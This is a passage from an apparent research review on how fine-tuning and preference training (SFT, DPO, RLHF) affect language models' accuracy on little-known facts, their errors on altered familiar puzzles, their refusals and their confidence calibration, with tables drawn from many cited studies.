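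Tülu 3 is closer to current practice and isolates the preference stage better, so its results deserve more weight. They show that preference training can move a model away from popular falsehoods when the judge can recognise true answers and prefers them. Li and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect the same effect from data that nobody selected for accuracy.

### Famous misconceptions are an easy case

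The myths in TruthfulQA and their corrections are both well known. Lin and colleagues attached a source to every question, often a Wikipedia page, and none of the questions needs specialised knowledge. A base model's training data probably includes many articles explaining that breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck, so preference training may only have to make the model answer like those articles instead of repeating the superstition.

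Preference training could raise a model's score on TruthfulQA without making the model better at telling true claims from false ones. The questions are of a recognisable type, and a model could learn that the right answer to a question about mirrors, vampires or cracking knuckles is usually a denial. That habit could cause errors on obscure subjects, because some true facts sound like superstitions. For example, the model might deny a real but little-known side effect of a herbal remedy.

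Lin and colleagues' trivia versions of the questions, which keep the form of the originals but don't involve a misconception, could help detect such a habit. If a model did better on the originals after DPO but became more likely to deny true statements on the trivia versions, it would have learned the style of debunking more than the facts.

Lin and colleagues caution that a high TruthfulQA score doesn't imply truthfulness in specialised fields. The Tülu 3 results support this, since the DPO stage raised the 70B model's TruthfulQA score by 12.2 points but lowered its PopQA score by 2.3. A judge who knows that breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck may not know who directed an obscure film.

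### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Altered puzzles avoid the problem of famous corrections. If a tester changes a detail of a well-known puzzle so that the usual solution fails, the training text will contain many copies of the old solution and probably none of the new one.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and all end up maroon. Human graders marked the answers. All ten models, including the five below, did worse on the easier puzzles than on the originals.

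| Model | Original puzzles correct | Simplified puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The familiar wording caused some of the errors. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the simplified puzzles with new settings, for instance replacing the chameleons with football fans who switch teams. Every model they tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, while o3's rose only from 75% to 80%. On the full set, 31 of GPT-4o's 97 answers were wrong and almost exactly reproduced the solution to the original puzzle.

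Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found similar failures with 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. In one, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The stock answer is that the river is frozen, but this version is set on a hot day, so the better answer is that the dog has no fur. The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but on the variations o3 got 59.7% right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 54.4% and GPT-4o got 29.5%. Extra instructions, such as not to make assumptions about missing information, raised the accuracy of five open models by 5 to 10 points.

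More recent models still have the problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real riddles and on lookalikes that had a plain, literal answer. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes, which the models often answered as if there were a trick. Given the first 40% of a real riddle, the models reproduced the rest almost word for word in up to 43% of cases, and the models that did this most often also solved the most real riddles. This points to memorised text, which models mostly acquire in pretraining.

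Training a model to reason at length seems to help overall, judging by o3's lead over GPT-4o, but the extra reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without reasoning training correctly concluded that the number of rabbits would stay the same. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, decided the infertility must be temporary, and gave the usual growing sequence.

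Models don't seem to favour a published solution when other answers are equally valid. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original one. With the order of presentation randomised, three models gave the original solution about as often as forecast from their search procedures, with differences of at most 0.6 percentage points. The margins of error were about five or six points, and the models may never have seen these particular puzzles in training. Still, the result suggests that the failures on altered puzzles depend on recognising a famous text, not on a general pull toward published answers.

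None of these results compares a model before and after preference training. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that alignment makes the problem worse by favouring agreement and style over accuracy, but their experiments don't test this. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 can't show whether this is true either, because both are finished models and o3 was also trained to reason. Running the altered puzzles on Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints, with many samples per puzzle, would provide the missing comparison.

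### When the experts are wrong

On TruthfulQA's questions, popular opinion is wrong but reference works are usually right. Preference training is harder to get right when only a minority of experts are correct. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was responsible. Careful raters at the time would have marked down an answer that agreed with Marshall and Warren, and textbooks would have supported the raters.

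A question about the cause of ulcers is no longer a useful test, because the textbooks have been corrected and models are trained on the new ones. A researcher could instead train a model only on text from before the correction, using preference data that reflected the consensus of the time. Or they could keep the SFT and preference-trained versions of a current model and compare them once new discoveries have overturned some accepted answers. Either test would also need minority claims that turned out to be false, because otherwise a model that always gave the minority answer would get a perfect score.

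## Controlled fine-tuning experiments with little-known facts

Researchers can train copies of one model on datasets that differ in a single respect and attribute any consistent difference between the copies to that respect. Comparisons of released models don't allow this, because developers change many things at once. The best-known controlled experiments on little-known facts date from 2024 and mostly concern supervised fine-tuning (SFT). There are fewer experiments on preference training itself.

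### Training on obscure subjects

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, tested whether the popularity of the facts in a training set matters when all of them are true. They took PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations, and kept only those with the most frequent answer of each type (USA, soccer or actor). They then split the questions in half by the popularity of their subjects. The popular half included a question about the occupation of Vanessa Angel (popularity 157,667), and the obscure half included one about that of Edwin Wallock (68). Both halves had the same three answers, and the test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to reply "actor" would fail.

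Accuracy was 44.5% after fine-tuning on the popular half and 37.4% after fine-tuning on the obscure half. Without fine-tuning it was 20.1%, so even the obscure half helped, probably by teaching the answer format. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the best-known fifth of the test questions, but the one trained on the popular half did increasingly better than the other as questions about less famous people were added.

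The pattern also appeared with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the ordinary versions of PopQA and Entity Questions (another set built from Wikidata) and on history questions from MMLU. Training on better-known facts gave an advantage of roughly 4 to 7 points. On the history questions, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the most familiar examples, 58.8% after training on all of them and 55.6% after training on the least familiar. But on PopQA and Entity Questions, training on a randomly chosen half of the data worked almost as well as training on the popular half. Including familiar facts seems to prevent most of the damage, and real SFT data usually contains many of them.

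### From the name to the question type

Ghosal and colleagues explain the result with a simplified one-layer transformer. For a question about a person's occupation, the name raises the scores of answers the model associates with that person, while the question type raises the scores of answers that are common for such questions, such as "actor". Attention determines how much weight the name and the question type each get.

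Each training step moves attention toward either the person's name or the question type, whichever better predicts the training answer. A famous name predicts it well because pretraining strengthens the association every time the fact appears. An obscure name predicts little, so attention moves to the question type. Because all questions about occupations share that wording, the shift affects answers about every person, and it accumulates over many steps.

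A hypothetical example shows why obscure facts suffer first. Suppose the question type adds 4 points to "actor", while the name adds 12 points to "writer" for a famous writer and 4 for an obscure one, with each weighted by its share of the model's attention. If the name gets 60% of the attention and the question type gets 40%, the model answers "writer" for both the famous writer (7.2 to 1.6) and the obscure one (2.4 to 1.6). If training cuts the name's share to 40% and raises the question type's to 60%, the model still answers "writer" for the famous writer (4.8 to 2.4) but answers "actor" for the obscure one (2.4 to 1.6). It gives this wrong answer even though it still encodes the correct fact, with the association between the name and "writer" as strong as before.

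In a simulation, the researchers ensured that every fact had appeared in pretraining and that the model could recall it in the original format. Training on popular facts still gave about 10% better accuracy, though the advantage shrank as pretraining went on. Training on a fact the model has already seen can therefore do harm if the model stores that fact weakly. In the real Llama model, the copy trained on popular subjects also paid more attention to names. This fits the explanation, but the change in attention could accompany the loss of accuracy without causing it.

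Ghosal and colleagues did not study preference training, but their simplified model implies that DPO on obscure subjects is harmful mainly when the raters get them wrong. With one-word answers, a DPO step moves attention toward the name if the name favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more than the question type does. Suppose the question is about an obscure journalist, and the two answers are "journalist" and "actor". Attention moves toward the name if the rater picks "journalist", even if the model barely knows the person. If the rater picks "actor" because it sounds likelier, attention moves toward the question type instead, and the damage can spread to answers about other people.

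### Facts that are new to the model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted training facts by how reliably the model could already recall them instead of by popularity. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with ten different sets of solved examples, and each time took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. For about 36% of the facts, none of the 170 answers was correct, and the researchers counted these facts as unknown.

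They then trained copies of the model, each on the same number of facts from a single category. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, either when training stopped at peak accuracy on separate questions or after 50 passes through the data. No training fact appeared in the test.

| Training facts | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Best-known test facts, 50 passes |
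|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes the top answer | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never produced | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model's top answer was wrong for nearly half of the test facts it had always got right before. The model had not simply become cautious, since nothing in this training data taught it to decline to answer.

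But the model learned unknown facts slowly. When training stopped early, it had learned few of them, and removing them from a mixed dataset made almost no difference to accuracy. Over the whole of training, accuracy was about 0.08 points lower for each percentage point of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and about 0.07 points higher for each percentage point made up of known facts it had learned. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that the training data didn't include, so learning where unfamiliar places are could affect answers about who founded a company.

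Training worked best on facts the model sometimes got right, rather than those it always got right. This doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues' results, because the popular half of a dataset probably contains both kinds. A developer who trained only on the facts the model knows most securely would therefore exclude too much.

*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports the same basic ranking for LLaMA-7B, with known facts the best training data, a mixture second, and unknown facts the worst.

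Researchers disagree about what happens to the lost facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and treats the damage as forgetting, in which new facts interfere with old ones. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the old facts remain stored but the model stops using the subject's name to look them up. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work showing a cruder effect, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A little training on famous subjects should restore the lost answers if the model has stopped attending to the name, but not if new facts have overwritten old ones.

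### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that fine-tuning also sets a model's default reply to questions beyond its knowledge. When a model is trained on questions it can't answer, it learns what answers to such questions tend to look like, and then gives that kind of answer to new unfamiliar questions.

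The researchers showed this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. After training, the model split its answers to unfamiliar test questions almost evenly between B and C, but mostly chose the right letter on familiar ones.

In an experiment on TriviaQA, researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to decline mainly when a test question was unfamiliar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model declined questions it could answer as readily as those it couldn't. So the number of "I don't know" labels matters less than which questions have them.

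Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of such refusals by changing the answers to "I don't know" for the unknown facts, which made up half of their dataset. With early stopping, the model trained on this version attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the real answers got 43.0% of all the questions right. Training on refusals therefore reduced right answers from 43% to about 36% of the test, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%.

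Kang and colleagues' results extend from SFT to reinforcement learning. They trained models with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it increasingly declined. This is expected, since a guess with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 on average, which is above zero only if p exceeds 60%. Raters implicitly set a similar trade-off in a preference dataset whenever they choose between a wrong answer and an honest refusal.

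Reward models also develop default responses to unfamiliar claims, and this finding is the study's most directly relevant to RLHF. Kang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter reward model on biographies written by GPT-3.5 and scored by an automatic fact-checker. GPT-3.5 presumably had more factual knowledge than the reward model, so some claims unfamiliar to the reward model had earned high scores because they were true. After training, the reward model overrated unfamiliar claims in general. A second reward model, trained on biographies written by Llama 2 7B itself, where unfamiliar claims were usually false, did not overrate them.

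The choice of reward model greatly affected the accuracy of the language models trained with it. On average, 47% of the facts in the SFT model's biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The second reward model reduced the number of false statements without reducing the number of true ones. In both tasks, even training with the flawed first reward model improved accuracy over SFT, but a reward model that gives overly high scores to claims it can't check loses much of the possible improvement.

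### Keeping SFT within the base model's knowledge

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) applies these findings to ordinary chat data, where one answer may contain dozens of claims. The study started from 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers. In its main method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model breaks each answer into claims and writes five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if the answers to at least two questions support it and the answers to no more than two contradict it. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

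The researchers asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure, and compared the claims with Wikipedia. The table also includes the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and an experiment in which the researchers varied only the share of known claims in the training answers.

| Model | People declined | True claims | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
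| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B, all claims known | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B, half known | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, none known | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

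Recall Rewrite halved the number of true claims, but the figures imply that it cut false ones by more than three quarters, from about 9,000 to 2,000. Most of the change came from refusals. In a person-by-person comparison, the model almost always declined to answer where ordinary SFT had produced false claims. The method's side effects included refusals of 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, but the model's average on four general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

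The rows with different shares of known claims provide the causal evidence, because the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data (302) were the same each time. The model trained only on known claims declined to answer about 214 people, while the model trained only on unknown ones declined for 4. Kang and colleagues' account offers a possible explanation. When every claim in the training answers is known, the refusals are the only examples of how to respond to unfamiliar material. When the answers also contain unknown claims, the model is also trained to state unfamiliar material as fact. The comparison did not control for answer length, and the answers with only known claims were longer, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6.

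When the model knew half of the claims in its fine-tuning data, the share of its statements that were true was hardly higher than when it knew none of them. This is less encouraging than Ghosal and colleagues' finding that training on a random half of the data worked nearly as well as training on the popular half, but their test gave no credit for declining to answer.

The Olmo 3 rows compare released checkpoints and are not a controlled experiment, but they show an effect that the PopQA scores could not. After DPO, the model declined to write about 191 more people but still produced more true claims, because it wrote more about the others. False claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200. On a second test, which covered 500 varied subjects, DPO also increased the number of true claims, but the share of claims that were true fell from 77.9% to 76.6%. Becker and colleagues did not apply DPO to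 their own Recall Rewrite models, so it is unknown whether combining the two methods would give a larger improvement.

### Preference training on factual answers

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training for accuracy on one task also improves accuracy on others. They had Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct write several biographies of each person in a set of famous people. For each model, they formed about 2,700 pairs of biographies, in which the preferred one had the larger share of true claims. They trained each model with DPO and four related methods, then tested it on biographies, open-ended explanations, questions with a false premise, and short factual questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3 as percentages.

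| Training | Biographies | Explanations | False premises | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| IPO | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.8 | 56.2 |
| KTO | 86.2 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| CPO | 91.3 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 67.2 |
| RSO | 89.8 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 70.8 |

Accuracy on the short questions fell with all five methods for both Llama 3 and Llama 2. Some of the drops are too small to mean much on 946 questions, but Llama 2's accuracy also declined sharply as the number of preference pairs grew, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The results on false-premise questions are less consistent. Four methods made Llama 3 much worse, while all five improved Llama 2, which started at only 23.0%.

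Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training was too superficial to change the models' behaviour outside biographies, because it altered less than a third as many word choices in the explanations as in the biographies. That could explain why the explanations hardly improved, but not why the short answers got worse, since a model that hadn't changed would have kept its score. More likely, the models picked up habits from long biographies that don't suit short questions. When the researchers added preference pairs built from short trivia questions, accuracy on the short questions rose above its original level in all ten cases, so the biography training can't have permanently damaged the models' knowledge of the facts.

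This is the clearest controlled evidence that preference training can lower factual accuracy, even when a fact-checker chooses the preferred responses. But the researchers did not sort the test questions by popularity, so it isn't evidence about rare facts.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) test obscure subjects more directly. They trained three finished chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions from PopQA, using SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, and tested them on other PopQA facts with no reasoning allowed. DPO raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points, SFT by 4.7 to 6.0, and reinforcement learning by 5.3 to 7.9. Like the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints, these results suggest that DPO has little effect, good or bad, on the accuracy of a model's top answers about obscure subjects.

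The same study reached the opposite conclusion from the SFT experiments when the training reward depended only on whether an answer was correct. For two other question sets, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to every training question, then trained separate copies of the model on equally large groups of easy and hard facts. Training on questions the model had got right in at least half of the samples produced 31% of the gain from using all the data, compared with 83% for questions it had never got right.

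Facts that the model never recalls were the worst training data for SFT and the best for reinforcement learning. This is probably because SFT makes the model imitate an answer whether or not it has any trace of the fact, while reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced it. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens facts that the model had stored but rarely gave, and does not reinforce those it never learned.

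Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 PopQA questions that it couldn't answer. The subject and answer of each question never appeared close together in a large public collection of text. They then tested the model on 208 well-documented facts that it had also failed to give. Reinforcement learning recovered 10.1% of these facts, while SFT recovered 1.0%. Reinforcement learning recovered only 3.4% when it reused answers sampled before training instead of sampling new ones. DPO usually works from a fixed set of answers too, which may be one reason it gained so little in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

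### The missing experiment

Neither of these reinforcement learning studies used raters' preferences, and no published experiment appears to have varied the popularity of the facts in preference pairs while holding everything else fixed. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could take Ghosal and colleagues' two sets of questions, pair each true answer with a plausible false one, and train the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint on each set with DPO. In a second version, people who can't look anything up would choose the preferred answers. The simplified transformer predicts little harm from correct pairs about obscure people, but a spreading loss of accuracy if raters keep choosing the occupation that sounds more likely. The researcher would need to sample many answers per question and count refusals separately.

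Most of the models in these experiments had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and many were trained on a few thousand examples of one kind. The experiments show that the choice of training facts can change a model's accuracy on other facts, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a recipe as large and varied as Tülu 3's, or in a model that has stored nearly every fact in the test. Developers may also have removed some of the cause already. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took care to align the instruction data for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that, at the learning rate used in the original DPO paper, accuracy dropped sharply late in training with every preference method tested, a risk that applies regardless of how well known the facts are.

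## Confidence and refusals before and after preference training

A wrong answer about an obscure subject does less harm if it comes with a signal that it is a guess. Preference training can weaken that signal without changing any answers, because a model's confidence and its accuracy are separate properties.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, often into ten bands, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers.

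Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 95% confident on five of them and gets four right, and it is 85% confident on the other five and gets two right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first group and 45 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.30.

A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows both measures for the same ten answers at different levels of confidence.

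| | Confidence, first five (four right) | Confidence, other five (two right) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Overconfident, order kept | 95% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Overconfident, order lost | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Same confidence throughout | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is 60% in every row. The overconfidence in the second row is fairly easy to correct, because the model is still more confident where it is more often right. In the third row, its confidence no longer varies with how often it is right. The last row has a perfect ECE, but a user can't tell from the model's confidence which answers to check.

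Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or they can prompt the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". Token probabilities suit multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. On open questions, these probabilities also depend on how the answer is phrased, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. A third method is to sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence.

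### GPT-4 and other early evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, two plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The base model was well calibrated and the post-trained one was less so. Yet OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams it used. A model can become less calibrated without becoming less accurate, so the plots are not evidence that post-training made GPT-4 forget anything.

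Poor calibration can still be a serious problem for users. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 assigned its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Kadavath and colleagues had already found, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), that a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated. In what they called a quick experiment, they largely fixed this on several tests by raising the model's temperature to 2.5. The scores behind the token probabilities are divided by the temperature, so raising it spreads probability more evenly but doesn't change which answer is most likely.

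One would expect this result if RLHF had mostly sharpened the model. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on each of a group of questions and is right 60% of the time. Sharpening that raises this probability to 0.885, as in the theory section's worked example, would leave accuracy at 60% and make the model overconfident by 28.5 points. A temperature of 3 would exactly reverse the sharpening for one-token answers. Kadavath and colleagues caution that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

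Asking a model to state its confidence seemed to offer another way around the problem. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). The study compared two ways of getting confidence from finished models, so it doesn't show whether preference training made stated confidence better or worse calibrated.

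### More accurate and more overconfident

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. They tested six pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU, first giving both versions the same plain prompt.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Instruct: accuracy | Base: ECE | Instruct: ECE |
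|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 |

Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) both rose in all six models, by an average of 3.7 points and 0.131 respectively. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027, so most of the change came from the weights.

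Stated confidence was also less well calibrated in the instruct models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, again without the template, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.55 for the instruct models. These figures are much higher than those in the table partly because the researchers asked about each of the four answer options separately. A model that assigns 80% confidence to all four scores very badly, since only one can be correct.

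The instruct models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence, and GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency. Pasting a chatbot's answer into a new question should therefore get a less overconfident estimate than asking the chatbot whether it is sure of what it just said.

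However, MMLU is a poor measure of accuracy on rare facts. Gemma 3 27B gained 1.4 points on it after post-training, but lost roughly 30 points in Khalil and Mourad's test, where it had to give the areas of lakes and other places from memory. Choosing among four options is much easier than recalling a figure, and a model can improve at multiple choice while getting worse at recall.

### Separating SFT from preference training

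Comparing only base and instruct models can't show which training stage made calibration worse. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The questions came from two mathematics sets, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

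Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the loss that pretraining and SFT minimise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of two-answer questions but is right only 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 cuts the loss to 0.673, so training tends to remove the overconfidence, as long as the model can identify in advance which questions belong to the group. They prove that an idealised model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left to make.

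DPO and RLHF don't have this built-in correction. A slight difference in reward can make one answer far more probable than another, even when the favored answer is often wrong (see the theory section).

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes a similar argument and adds an experiment. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same data from seven tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

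| | Accuracy, seven tasks | AUROC, seven tasks | ECE, seven tasks | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 | 52.5% | 0.908 | 0.050 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 | 54.4% | 0.869 | 0.191 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 | 53.3% | 0.851 | 0.172 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the figures only partly support this. Both methods lowered ECE, and the only average that got worse was DPO's AUROC, mainly because of school mathematics and a set of yes-or-no questions. On TriviaQA, the task closest to recalling facts, DPO improved both measures. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation on TriviaQA, where DPO's accuracy fell by almost a point.

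The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it was overconfident before the experiment began. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, which ordinary preference data seldom includes. The experiment is good evidence that SFT repairs calibration better than DPO or GRPO when all three have suitable data, but it is weak evidence about what DPO does to a freshly fine-tuned model. Nakkiran and colleagues' three checkpoints are a better comparison for that question, although they come from a single family of 7-billion-parameter models.

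### Reward models that favour confident answers

Sharpening accounts for overconfident probabilities, but a model can also learn to sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models encourage this. They added a stated confidence score from 0 to 10 to pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a standard test for reward models. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and one with a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad.

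A reward model like this gives a language model higher scores for claiming certainty, regardless of what it knows. The effect on the trained model depends on whether the training prompts give it a chance to make such claims. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with RLHF on ordinary prompts, then repeated the training with a request for a confidence score added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They tested both versions on six sets of questions.

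Compared with the SFT model, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell on four of the six sets with ordinary prompts and direct answers, but rose on five with the added requests. The paper's summary that standard RLHF worsens calibration is therefore too simple for this model. On Mistral 7B, ordinary RLHF raised ECE on five sets, but by less than two points on each.

Accuracy and calibration again moved in opposite directions in the version trained with confidence requests. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.1% after SFT to 44.1%, but its calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.46 to 0.55. The section on remedies covers attempts to correct the reward.

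### Why rare facts are the worst case

A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, while one that is right 20% of the time can be overconfident by as much as 80. Lower accuracy on rare facts therefore leaves far more room for misleading confidence, and users are least able to check these facts from memory.

Kalai's birthday is an extreme case. A calibrated model with no information about it would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Asked ten times, it would probably name ten different dates, and the user could tell from the disagreement that it was guessing. A heavily sharpened model might answer 1 January every time, so the user wouldn't have that sign.

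Xie and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested five released models on TriviaQA from memory and again with up to five retrieved documents per question. All five were worse calibrated from memory. With documents, expected calibration error fell from 0.411 to 0.244 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.181 to 0.124 for Qwen3 30B. The questions were the same, so the extra error came from relying on recall.

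The same researchers also tested a system that retrieved documents only if Qwen3-4B-Instruct's confidence in its first answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because the model was nearly always close to certain that it was right or close to certain that it was wrong. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With the original model, looking up the least confident 25% still captured about half of the possible gain in accuracy, but there was almost no way to use its confidence to identify answers that were merely doubtful.

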